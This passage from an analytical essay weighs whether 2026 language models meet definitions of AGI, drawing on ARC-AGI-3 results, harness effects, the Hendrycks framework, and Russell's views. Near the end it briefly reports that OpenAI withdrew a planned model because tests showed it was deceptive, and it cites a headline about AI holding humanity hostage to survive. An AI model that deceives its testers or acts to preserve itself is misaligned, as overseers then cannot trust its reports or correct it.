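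The best agents do not meet the strong reading, which requires a system to choose and revise its ultimate goals, because people set the goals in METR's tasks, in OpenAI's research and in the shop. They do meet the weak reading, because they carry out broad goals for hours without help, choose their own steps and often recover when a step goes wrong, although their performance gets worse as the work becomes longer and less well defined. The definition requires only a reasonable degree of self-control, which a human shopkeeper would still have after buying too many candles and falling behind on the rent.

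## Whether language models solve varied problems and learn new ones

The rest of the 2007 definition requires a system to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones that it didn't know about when its makers created it.

### Varied problems

Variety is most fairly judged from a single model's results, because a list of feats by different models could describe a system that nobody has built. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* covers the results in law and finance of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. In the legal test, the model receives a detailed brief, finds the relevant facts in several documents and writes a piece of work that has to meet every requirement. One invented citation reduces the score to zero. Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one question from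 the finance test, the model has to calculate from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the finance questions correctly on all five attempts.

The same model can control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which language models write the code that controls it. Astra got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus, but it couldn't get any laundry into the washing machine.

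An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, is that if no single line holds a network together, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Because Alpöge contributed, the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

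Goertzel and Pennachin did not count a bundle of specialist programs that share no knowledge as general intelligence. That objection doesn't apply to Astra or Sol, since each is one model that handles unrelated kinds of work. The settings vary too, from legal files and spreadsheets to a game screen and a simulated body, so the evidence also satisfies the strong reading of "contexts".

Few critics contest this clause, partly because it sets no level of performance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol at customer support and scientific programming. These findings concern how well a model does the work of 44 occupations, and a narrow program couldn't attempt most of that work.

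Breadth is also easier to establish than intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property which explains success. It argues that only the first survives scrutiny. A judge can test whether a system does well across many tasks by sampling tasks and counting successes, without a theory of what intelligence is. People may disagree about which tasks to sample, but Astra's range is wide enough that most reasonable samples would give the same answer.

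A more serious doubt concerns where the breadth comes from. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that ARC Prize published with its benchmark of that name, argues that models can automate work only in fields that their training covered well and where answers can be checked exactly. It adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way. If so, a model's breadth might be a very large collection of subjects it was trained on. The requirement to solve varied problems doesn't exclude such a model, and the best models meet it. The learning clause exists to exclude systems that can't go beyond the subjects they were trained on.

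### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

A system can be good at a task because it learns quickly or because it has had a great deal of practice. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, based his account of intelligence on this difference. In 2019 he proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of how well it performs particular tasks.

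Suppose two clerks both book complicated trips correctly nine times in ten, but one reached that level after 30 trips and the other after 3,000. If the firm switches to rail travel, with unfamiliar tickets and rules, the clerk who needed 30 trips will probably adapt better. On Chollet's account, that clerk is also more intelligent, even though the two are equally skilled today. The difference can be extreme in programs, because one trained on enough data can become highly skilled at one task and still have hardly any ability to learn another.

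ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than the learning clause of the 2007 definition, which requires a system to learn but not at any particular speed.

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle, a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule, such as "complete the pattern", and the test-taker must apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through problems at length before answering, made the first real progress. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

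Part of that progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points to a transcript of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solving a puzzle. The software sends each grid as an array of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. It also suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that solving a new one no longer required much adaptation.

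### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which it designed to make that kind of practice less useful. It consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't, for example, see a picture of a key and guess that it opens a door. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

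The designers also tested whether the games were different enough. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both in less than half the length of two separate solutions. They made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

The score depends on the number of actions, because each action is a piece of experience. Thinking between moves costs nothing. For each level,

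level score = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions that the agent took and *h* is the human baseline, with a limited bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 47 per cent.

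According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize obtained the baselines by bringing 458 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, giving them the same information that the models get, and allowing one attempt at each game. It first set the baseline at the second-best player's number of actions, but found that one lucky run could distort that figure and switched to the median.

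ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, the published figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48 per cent on these games. *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, accuses ARC Prize of choosing its measures to guarantee high human scores, since the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. The complaint is fair when applied to the 100 per cent claim.

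When the benchmark came out, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI looked into why a model that could settle open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games.

It found much of the cause in the harness, the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them. Once this record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing part of it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol generated about a sixth as much text.

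In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize tested it in the standard harness and in one that kept the model's reasoning between moves, and has since published both kinds of score for other models. The figures below are percentages from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
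| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it usually needed about as many actions as a person, though ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra tracked each game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

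Many researchers, according to Live Science, have pointed out that Astra's 99.9 per cent depended on special software, a harness, that OpenAI's rivals couldn't use. Rivals have since produced similar scores with their own versions. It is still reasonable to suspect that a harness can supply reasoning that the model should do itself. When ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on another game but left it at 0 on yet another. Astra's harness contained no strategies for particular games. It preserved the model's own reasoning, and the gain held across a set of games that the public has never seen. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score is the fairer comparison with them.

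Live Science also reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6 per cent, while the published version gave 99.9. ARC Prize's results include both scores, from two settings for how long the model thinks. Choosing the higher score makes the model look slightly better, but the lowest score at any setting with reasoning kept was 96.7 per cent.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system to be AGI, and it repeated this about Astra. Unlike managing a shop, the games are small and closed, each has a fixed goal, and the same action always has the same effect.

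The benchmark also measures something rather separate from practical competence. Dhar and colleagues found in 2025 that scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 poorly predicted which models people preferred. More recently, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but Live Science reported that the two tied at 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The tie doesn't count against Astra here, because the 2007 definition lists solving varied problems and learning new ones as separate requirements, and a good test of learning needn't correlate with tests of solving varied problems.

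OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize can't inspect the training data, and targeted training would explain the rise from below 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent in six months as well as a general advance would. But a model that has practised on other games still has to discover the rules of each new one, and it does so with less experience than most people need. The best models easily satisfy the weak reading of the learning clause, which accepts learning within one conversation.

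### Learning that lasts

Nothing that Astra learned in those games changed its weights, so it has to work out the same game again next time unless someone saves its reasoning.

Saved material has to reach the model through its input, which has a limited size. When the material exceeds that limit, the harness has to drop some of it, summarise it, or store it elsewhere and fetch it when needed, and each of these can lose information. The table above gives an idea of how much, because the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 in effect tests learning from a written record. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with that harness, so written notes can preserve much of what a model has worked out. The missing points represent reasoning that mattered but didn't get into the notes.

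Developers have found better ways to store what a model learns than plain notes. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the research papers in ARC Prize's 2026 competition by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. A full record keeps details that a summary might leave out and that later turn out to matter. Models can also save programs. In one ARC Prize experiment, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. A saved program is closer to a skill than a note is, because it works the same way each time and the model can build on it.

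Physical skills are harder to write down. In the robot benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra then completed 61 of its 100 attempts. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 trials, mostly because of trouble with grasping, and a written note that a plate slipped doesn't improve the robot's grip. The robot's control software may also be at fault. The benchmark had no comparison group without practice, so it can't show how much the saved instructions helped.

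Retraining does change the weights, and leading developers now do it often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Each release can bring every user new general abilities. But it won't teach the model one firm's invoice preferences, and it can make the model worse at some tasks, as Astra's lower scores in customer support suggest. The developer also decides what the model will learn, so retraining is poor evidence that the system itself learns from experience.

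A more direct approach is test-time training, in which software adjusts a model's weights on a task's few examples before the model answers. This method was the breakthrough of the 2024 ARC Prize competition, and the 2025 winner used it to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent on the same benchmark, and Faisal credits the year's gains to methods that adapt to each task, along with symbolic reasoning. Changing a model during use can therefore work very well, but adapting to one puzzle is much less than accumulating skills for years without damaging old ones, which *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* still listed as an open problem in 2026.

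An invented example illustrates the difference. A firm uses an agent to handle travel requests. The agent already knows about airlines, visas and spreadsheets, but not that the finance department rejects any receipt without a project code, or that the Porto office closes on 24 June. In its first week it handles 35 of 50 requests without a correction. After each correction it writes the lesson in a file, which the harness loads the next time the agent runs. By the tenth week the file has 200 entries, and the agent handles 45 of 50 requests without a correction.

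The firm then runs the same 50 requests with the file deleted, and the agent is back to 35, so all its improvement was in the file. The firm can copy the file to ten more agents, which then start at the tenth-week level, while a newly hired clerk has to start from the beginning. But some entries are out of date. An airline has changed its baggage rules, and the agent will follow the old note until a mistake shows that the note is wrong.

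The firm now asks for something new, a conference for 80 people. After ten weeks on the desk, a clerk has learned which departments cancel late and which hotels exaggerate their capacity, mostly without writing it down. The agent has the same general ability it had in its first week, plus 200 notes about individual trips. It may find the same pattern if it searches the notes for late cancellations, but otherwise the experience doesn't help it.

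The notes are part of the system being judged, so the agent has learned lasting things, and it solves problems in its tenth week that it couldn't solve in its first. It meets the wording of the preface's learning clause, even on the strong reading. It falls short of the editors' hope that each skill would make harder ones possible, because an agent's notes do that only when it retrieves the right ones and sees how they apply. This is the weakest of the four passes. A study that followed agents and new employees through the same job for several months could overturn it, for instance by finding that the agents stop improving after the first few weeks.

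### Goertzel's and Bach's objections

Goertzel has never accepted that language models are enough for AGI. In a 2023 paper about the chatbots of the time, he argued that improving them step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI, although they might form part of one. In September 2026 he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra helped him get more done, but that it only did faster what he could do on his own and lacked a creative spark.

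This is one expert's experience of one model. But a system that can do whatever Goertzel asks of it across his work is already solving varied complex problems, and the 2007 definition doesn't mention originality or require a machine to do anything its user can't. His complaint matters more under the 2012 restatement he wrote with Wang, which requires generalisation to "fundamentally new areas". ARC Prize's organisers see a similar gap. According to Faisal, they think current models can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has formalised it, and they plan to release a test of invention, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

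Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. Such a system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

Bach is right that a model reads vastly more than any person does before it is useful. Once trained, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player to master an unfamiliar game, so its need for data lies more in training than in later learning. A defender might compare that training to evolution, which also took a very long time to prepare people to learn quickly. The comparison is generous to the models, because a human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte and a model's training text takes up more than that.

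The figures support Bach on computing power. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, and it estimates the electricity equivalent of a player's brain at less than a tenth of a cent. But costs are falling quickly. Two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra did better on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. In any case, Goertzel and Pennachin would have treated the expense as a matter of efficiency, not intelligence.

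Small systems of the kind Bach wants exist for single tasks. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that researchers trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in about four hours on one chip. It can't write text, but it solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, as many as some language models thousands of times its size. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids with harder rules, it solved about 17 per cent.

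## Whether language models match humans in every relevant dimension

Russell's definition compares machines with people one ability at a time, so applying it requires a list of abilities. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and 32 co-authors published a detailed list in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which one of the co-authors, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop.

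The list leaves out three abilities that matter to Russell: making decisions over months or years, building up knowledge by using it, and controlling a body. Adding them makes 13 dimensions. Others might add more, but a system that is clearly behind humans on any of the 13 fails the definition whatever else the list contains.

### Ten domains and a total

Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They give ten domains 10 points each and divide those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, which means solving problems that can't be solved by habit, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. One question about what other people know is whether a shopper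 who carries a can of mouldy crisps to the till is likely to know about the mould.

The table gives a typical task for each domain and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
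| Mathematics | Solve a problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
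| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading a sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The framework specifies kinds of task but no fixed exam. A grader chooses the best tests available, rewords questions that may have appeared in a model's training data, and judges the answers, so two graders can reach different totals. Scores also depend on the model's settings. The published scores come from GPT-5's "Auto" mode, and its slower "thinking" mode might reason better but lose points for speed.

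GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model earned any points for storing new memories, or any of the 4 points for recalling facts without making them up.

The website of *A Definition of AGI* lists totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but for no model released in 2026. A current model would almost certainly score higher than GPT-5's 57, though any exact figure would be a guess. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to unstated rules, whereas GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the typical successful player.

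### Objections to the weights and the comparator

Equal weights are only one possible choice, as Hendrycks and his co-authors accept, and the total depends heavily on the weights even when every answer is marked the same way. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each receive 20 per cent of the weight, and the other seven domains share the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 74. If the three memory domains each receive 20 per cent instead, it falls to 44.

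A total of 100 requires mastery of all ten domains, so a history professor who can't tell which of two notes is higher would fall short. If many well-educated adults would also fall short, the standard is too high to be described as that of a well-educated adult.

The standard set by Hendrycks and his co-authors is too low for Russell's purposes. They deliberately exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everybody's knowledge and skills, whereas Russell had world champions and the LIGO observatory in mind. In writing, for example, GPT-5 got full marks in a domain whose sample tasks include a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. A year later, Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, still called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one commentator's opinion, but both judgements could be right, because writing a competent paragraph is much easier than writing an essay that people would choose to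 read.

A model that fell well short on these tests would probably fail Russell's definition too. One that passed them all might still fail it.

### Why a total cannot settle "every"

A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90 per cent overall, since each domain is worth 10 per cent. It would still fail Russell's definition, because people would be ahead in one dimension. *A Definition of AGI* contains almost the same example, a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories, and so would in effect have amnesia. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

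The total score is the mean of the ten domain scores, where 100 is the human level. An alternative is to use the minimum. Compare a forgetful system, which scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory, with one that scores 80 in every domain. The forgetful system has the higher mean, 90 to 80, but the lower minimum, 0 to 80. For a job that lasts longer than a day, the minimum is the better guide, because a worker who is slightly below human level at everything is more useful than one who can't remember the previous day.

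Russell's condition amounts to requiring that the lowest score be at least 100. A test based on the mean is equivalent only if scores are capped at 100 and the mean must be 100. The framework does cap its scores, so a model earns no more for settling a famous conjecture than for knowing calculus. Without the cap, a system with 200 in mathematics, 0 in memory and 100 in the other eight domains would pass with a mean of exactly 100, despite failing Russell's condition.

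The minimum is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not reflect the 30 points of progress between them. It is also sensitive to bad luck. If a system matches people everywhere and has a 95 per cent chance of passing any given test, it will pass all of ten tests about 60 per cent of the time and all of 50 tests about 8 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to count only the gaps that reappear on new tasks.

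### Whether the abilities rise together

If all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, a judge could measure a few and infer the rest. Psychologists find a weaker pattern of this kind in people, called the *g* factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar pattern in the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. The method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models. In tests on people, such a combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

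Krakauer compared language models' scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming. One combination of the scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. Krakauer thinks that the ability to search deeply for a solution may have become less closely linked to the ability to recall a wide range of facts.

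Four models are too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. The earlier figure is also doubtful, because early models were bad at everything and later ones were good at everything, so their scores would have risen together even if the abilities had nothing in common. Spelling and long jump would be correlated in the same way in a group of children aged five to 15, because older children tend to be better at both.

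Testing each dimension separately is safer. Even a strong general factor couldn't replace comparing the models with people, because ten models could rank in the same order on every test and all be worse than a child at loading a dishwasher.

### Where the models of late 2026 lead and lag

Models are furthest ahead in mathematics, and the lead is recent. About five years ago, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI researchers celebrated when a model scored 55 per cent on a set of school word problems, on which children aged nine to 12 had scored 60. The AGI Society's review reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

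Models also know more than any one person. With access to tools, Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions cover so many specialist subjects that no individual could answer more than a small share.

Astra's success rates on computer and office work range from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. It scores 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. Office workers would fail some of these tasks too, so the scores alone don't show whether Astra does better than they do.

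Evidence from ordinary work is more useful. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person a morning, while researchers presumably finish most of the work they take on. Models also did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks. They seem to be close to people or ahead of them when a job has a checkable result, but they are behind when part of the job is deciding what a good result would be.

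Models' memory has improved since GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. The framework's tests include recalling a grocery list and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that somebody explained earlier in the week. An agent that saves notes could pass many of these tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that relying on very long inputs fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and they suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

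Russell's definition concerns what a machine can do, so a workaround counts to the extent that it works. Saved notes work well for facts and rules, but less well for the unwritten judgement that a travel clerk builds up over ten weeks. People are probably still better at developing that judgement.

Vision is harder to judge. GPT-5 scored zero on reasoning about images, which includes mentally rotating shapes and choosing the flat pattern that folds into a cube. GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished a Pokémon game using only images of the screen, which requires some spatial awareness, but a simple game world is easier to interpret than a cluttered kitchen. In hearing, GPT-5 scored full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. Newer models may have caught up with ordinary adults on these tasks, but confirming that would require giving them the same tests.

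The widest gap is in physical work. In the simulated robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra got no laundry into the washing machine and the models hardly ever got a dish into the rack, though most ten-year-olds can do both. An evaluator could check whether the robot's control software caused these failures by having a person steer the same robot through that software. If the person filled the rack, the model would be the cause.

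Language models therefore fail Russell's definition. This is clear if controlling a body counts, or if the standard is the best human specialists in every field. If only mental abilities count and the standard is an ordinary adult, the case is narrower and rests on people's lead in lasting skill and open-ended work, which nobody has measured as carefully.

### A graded alternative

A pass-or-fail definition can't show how close a system came to meeting it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in *Position*. Their group at Google DeepMind included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.

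The scale rates a system's performance and whether it is narrow or general. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Above the Emerging level, the comparison is only with people who have the skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but physical tasks don't count.

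In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as Emerging AGI. They considered the models Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. No general system had reached the Competent level, which they thought best matched many existing definitions of AGI.

Morris and colleagues also warned that a firm rating would need a standard set of tasks, and there is still no agreed set. Given the office results, Competent is a plausible rating for the best models of 2026, and anything higher is doubtful. Legg still treats AGI as a future development. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI arriving by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

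Russell's definition is much stricter than the Competent level. It requires a system to match humans in every relevant dimension, while the Competent level requires this only for most tasks. A system could therefore fall below the median skilled adult on 49 of 100 tasks and still be a Competent AGI. Russell's definition is stricter still if "human capabilities" means those of the best people.

### Russell's own verdicts

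Russell has never said that language models meet his definition. In his opening statement to the Senate in July 2023, published as *AI Regulation* (2023), he said that LLMs "do not constitute AGI" but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that researchers weren't sure what shape the piece was or how it fitted. That December, he said that claims of AGI are hard to evaluate because people have no experience of anything that has absorbed thousands of times more text than any human, so an answer that looks original may be a blend of existing ones.

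By February 2026 he thought the field had taken "one and a half" major steps since ChatGPT appeared. The full step was GPT-4, which he told Sinha could reason about things that clearly weren't in its training data, and the half step was agents. But he put the chance that the industry's push for AGI would fail at about 75 per cent, because of current technical limitations. If it did fail, he expected a "mini ice age" in AI research lasting another decade.

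Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* gives his reasons. He had never accepted the argument that larger models and more computing power would lead to real intelligence. He said the models learn inefficiently and that making up for this with brute force would take an astronomical increase in computing.

In autumn 2026 he gave the Estonian public broadcaster ERR a deeper reason, in *TI pioneer*. Training a neural network amounts to training a circuit, he said, although engineers largely stopped wiring up circuits for their calculations once general-purpose computers let them write programs instead. A circuit wired to add ten-digit numbers can't add eleven-digit ones, for example, while a short program can add numbers of any length by repeating one step for each digit. If a network has to learn something like the circuit, it needs many more examples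 than a learner that finds the program, which would help to explain the inefficiency he complained of.

Researchers train circuits rather than programs because a small change to a program usually breaks it, so a training method can't improve it gradually. Russell would like programming languages robust enough to make gradual improvement possible. He compared the enthusiasm for LLMs to the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, and noted that LLMs exist only because some researchers kept working on neural networks during that boom.

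Russell's comments to The Information in early October were about control. OpenAI had scrapped a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive, and Russell said such a decision was "about time".

Russell's November remarks don't clearly show a change of mind. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports him as saying that AGI is one to four years away. The Hindustan Times's fuller account of the talk attributes the dates to the heads of AI companies, whose estimates run from 2027 to 2030, or one to four years from 2026. Russell added that they see more of the latest models than he does and that he didn't know where the leading edge was. He may have been passing on their forecast, so the 75 per cent from February remains the clearest estimate of his own. On either account, he thinks AGI hasn't arrived.

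### The mathematical results as a test of his case

In October OpenAI released solutions to open problems in mathematics, in 372 papers according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz counted solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems and put the average computing budget at three hours per question. Mint reports that Russell told his November audience that one OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in a few days.

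These figures are broadly consistent. If each problem took three hours, 100 copies of a model could work through 4,000 problems in five days. The system solved 10 per cent of the problems by Russell's figure and 18 per cent of the most prominent ones by Mowshowitz's, so its successes weren't confined to obscure questions.

Models solved hundreds of previously unsolved problems, which counts against Russell's case in one respect. If they learned so inefficiently that they could handle only what their training covered densely, they should do worst on such problems, because the training text contains no solutions to copy. Models can also get around the limits of a fixed circuit, because a model that writes out its working runs the same network repeatedly, and an agent can write and run ordinary programs. Russell accepts part of this, and told ERR that a network that reasons before answering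 can do more work on a hard question, much as a chess player needs longer for a difficult move.

But mathematics suits current methods unusually well. Its answers are right or wrong, as Mint points out, so models can learn from their mistakes. When a program can mark every attempt, a developer can give a model as much practice as the computing budget allows, and inefficient learning matters much less. A model can't practise managing a shop this way, because each attempt would take months and the result would depend partly on luck. Russell's objection could therefore hold for most paid work even if it fails for mathematics.

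Besides scaling up models, developers trained them on checkable problems, gave them long periods to reason and built better harnesses. So the mathematical results don't refute Russell's claim that scale alone would not be enough. They do make his forecast look too pessimistic, because the industry's current approach combines scale with all these methods.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and must interpret the results. The human contribution doesn't always require long training, since some of November's results came from a 16-year-old student running an AI system from her laptop.

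Understanding the results may be the harder part. According to Mowshowitz, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At 50 lines a page, the shorter version would still fill about 1,500 pages. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, which include a method for breaking signals into their frequencies that is faster only in theory. He expects that mathematicians would find uses for some of the new ideas if they understood them.

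Russell told NDTV that AI systems have overtaken the mathematics professors. The evidence supports this well for proving theorems, but less well for choosing worthwhile questions and explaining why an answer is true. Someone who counts these as separate dimensions could deny that models have overtaken people even in mathematics.

Physics is a further test because it has no equivalent of Lean to check whether a theory is true. In late November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, on combining gravity with quantum theory. Nathaniel Craig used the same model to propose a way of defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of subatomic particles, on a grid of points in space and time, a problem physicists have worked on for more than 50 years. Inc. Russia reports that physicists are still debating the gravity paper and that Craig thinks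 his proposal needs more work before anyone can apply it. If both hold up, current methods will have succeeded at a kind of problem whose answers no program can check, and Russell's estimate of 75 per cent will be harder to defend.

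## The argument that language models are already AGI, and the replies

In July 2023, Russell told the Senate that LLMs did not constitute AGI. Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, took the opposite view that October in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay written with the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Four scholars in San Diego made a fuller case in 2026, and critics have disputed almost every step of their argument.

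### From "sparks" to arrival

Earlier in 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made a more cautious claim in their paper on GPT-4, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to Krakauer's summary, they showed that GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Their title suggests only the beginnings of AGI, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models had already achieved its most important parts. Morris and colleagues listed both views among those that experts held that year.

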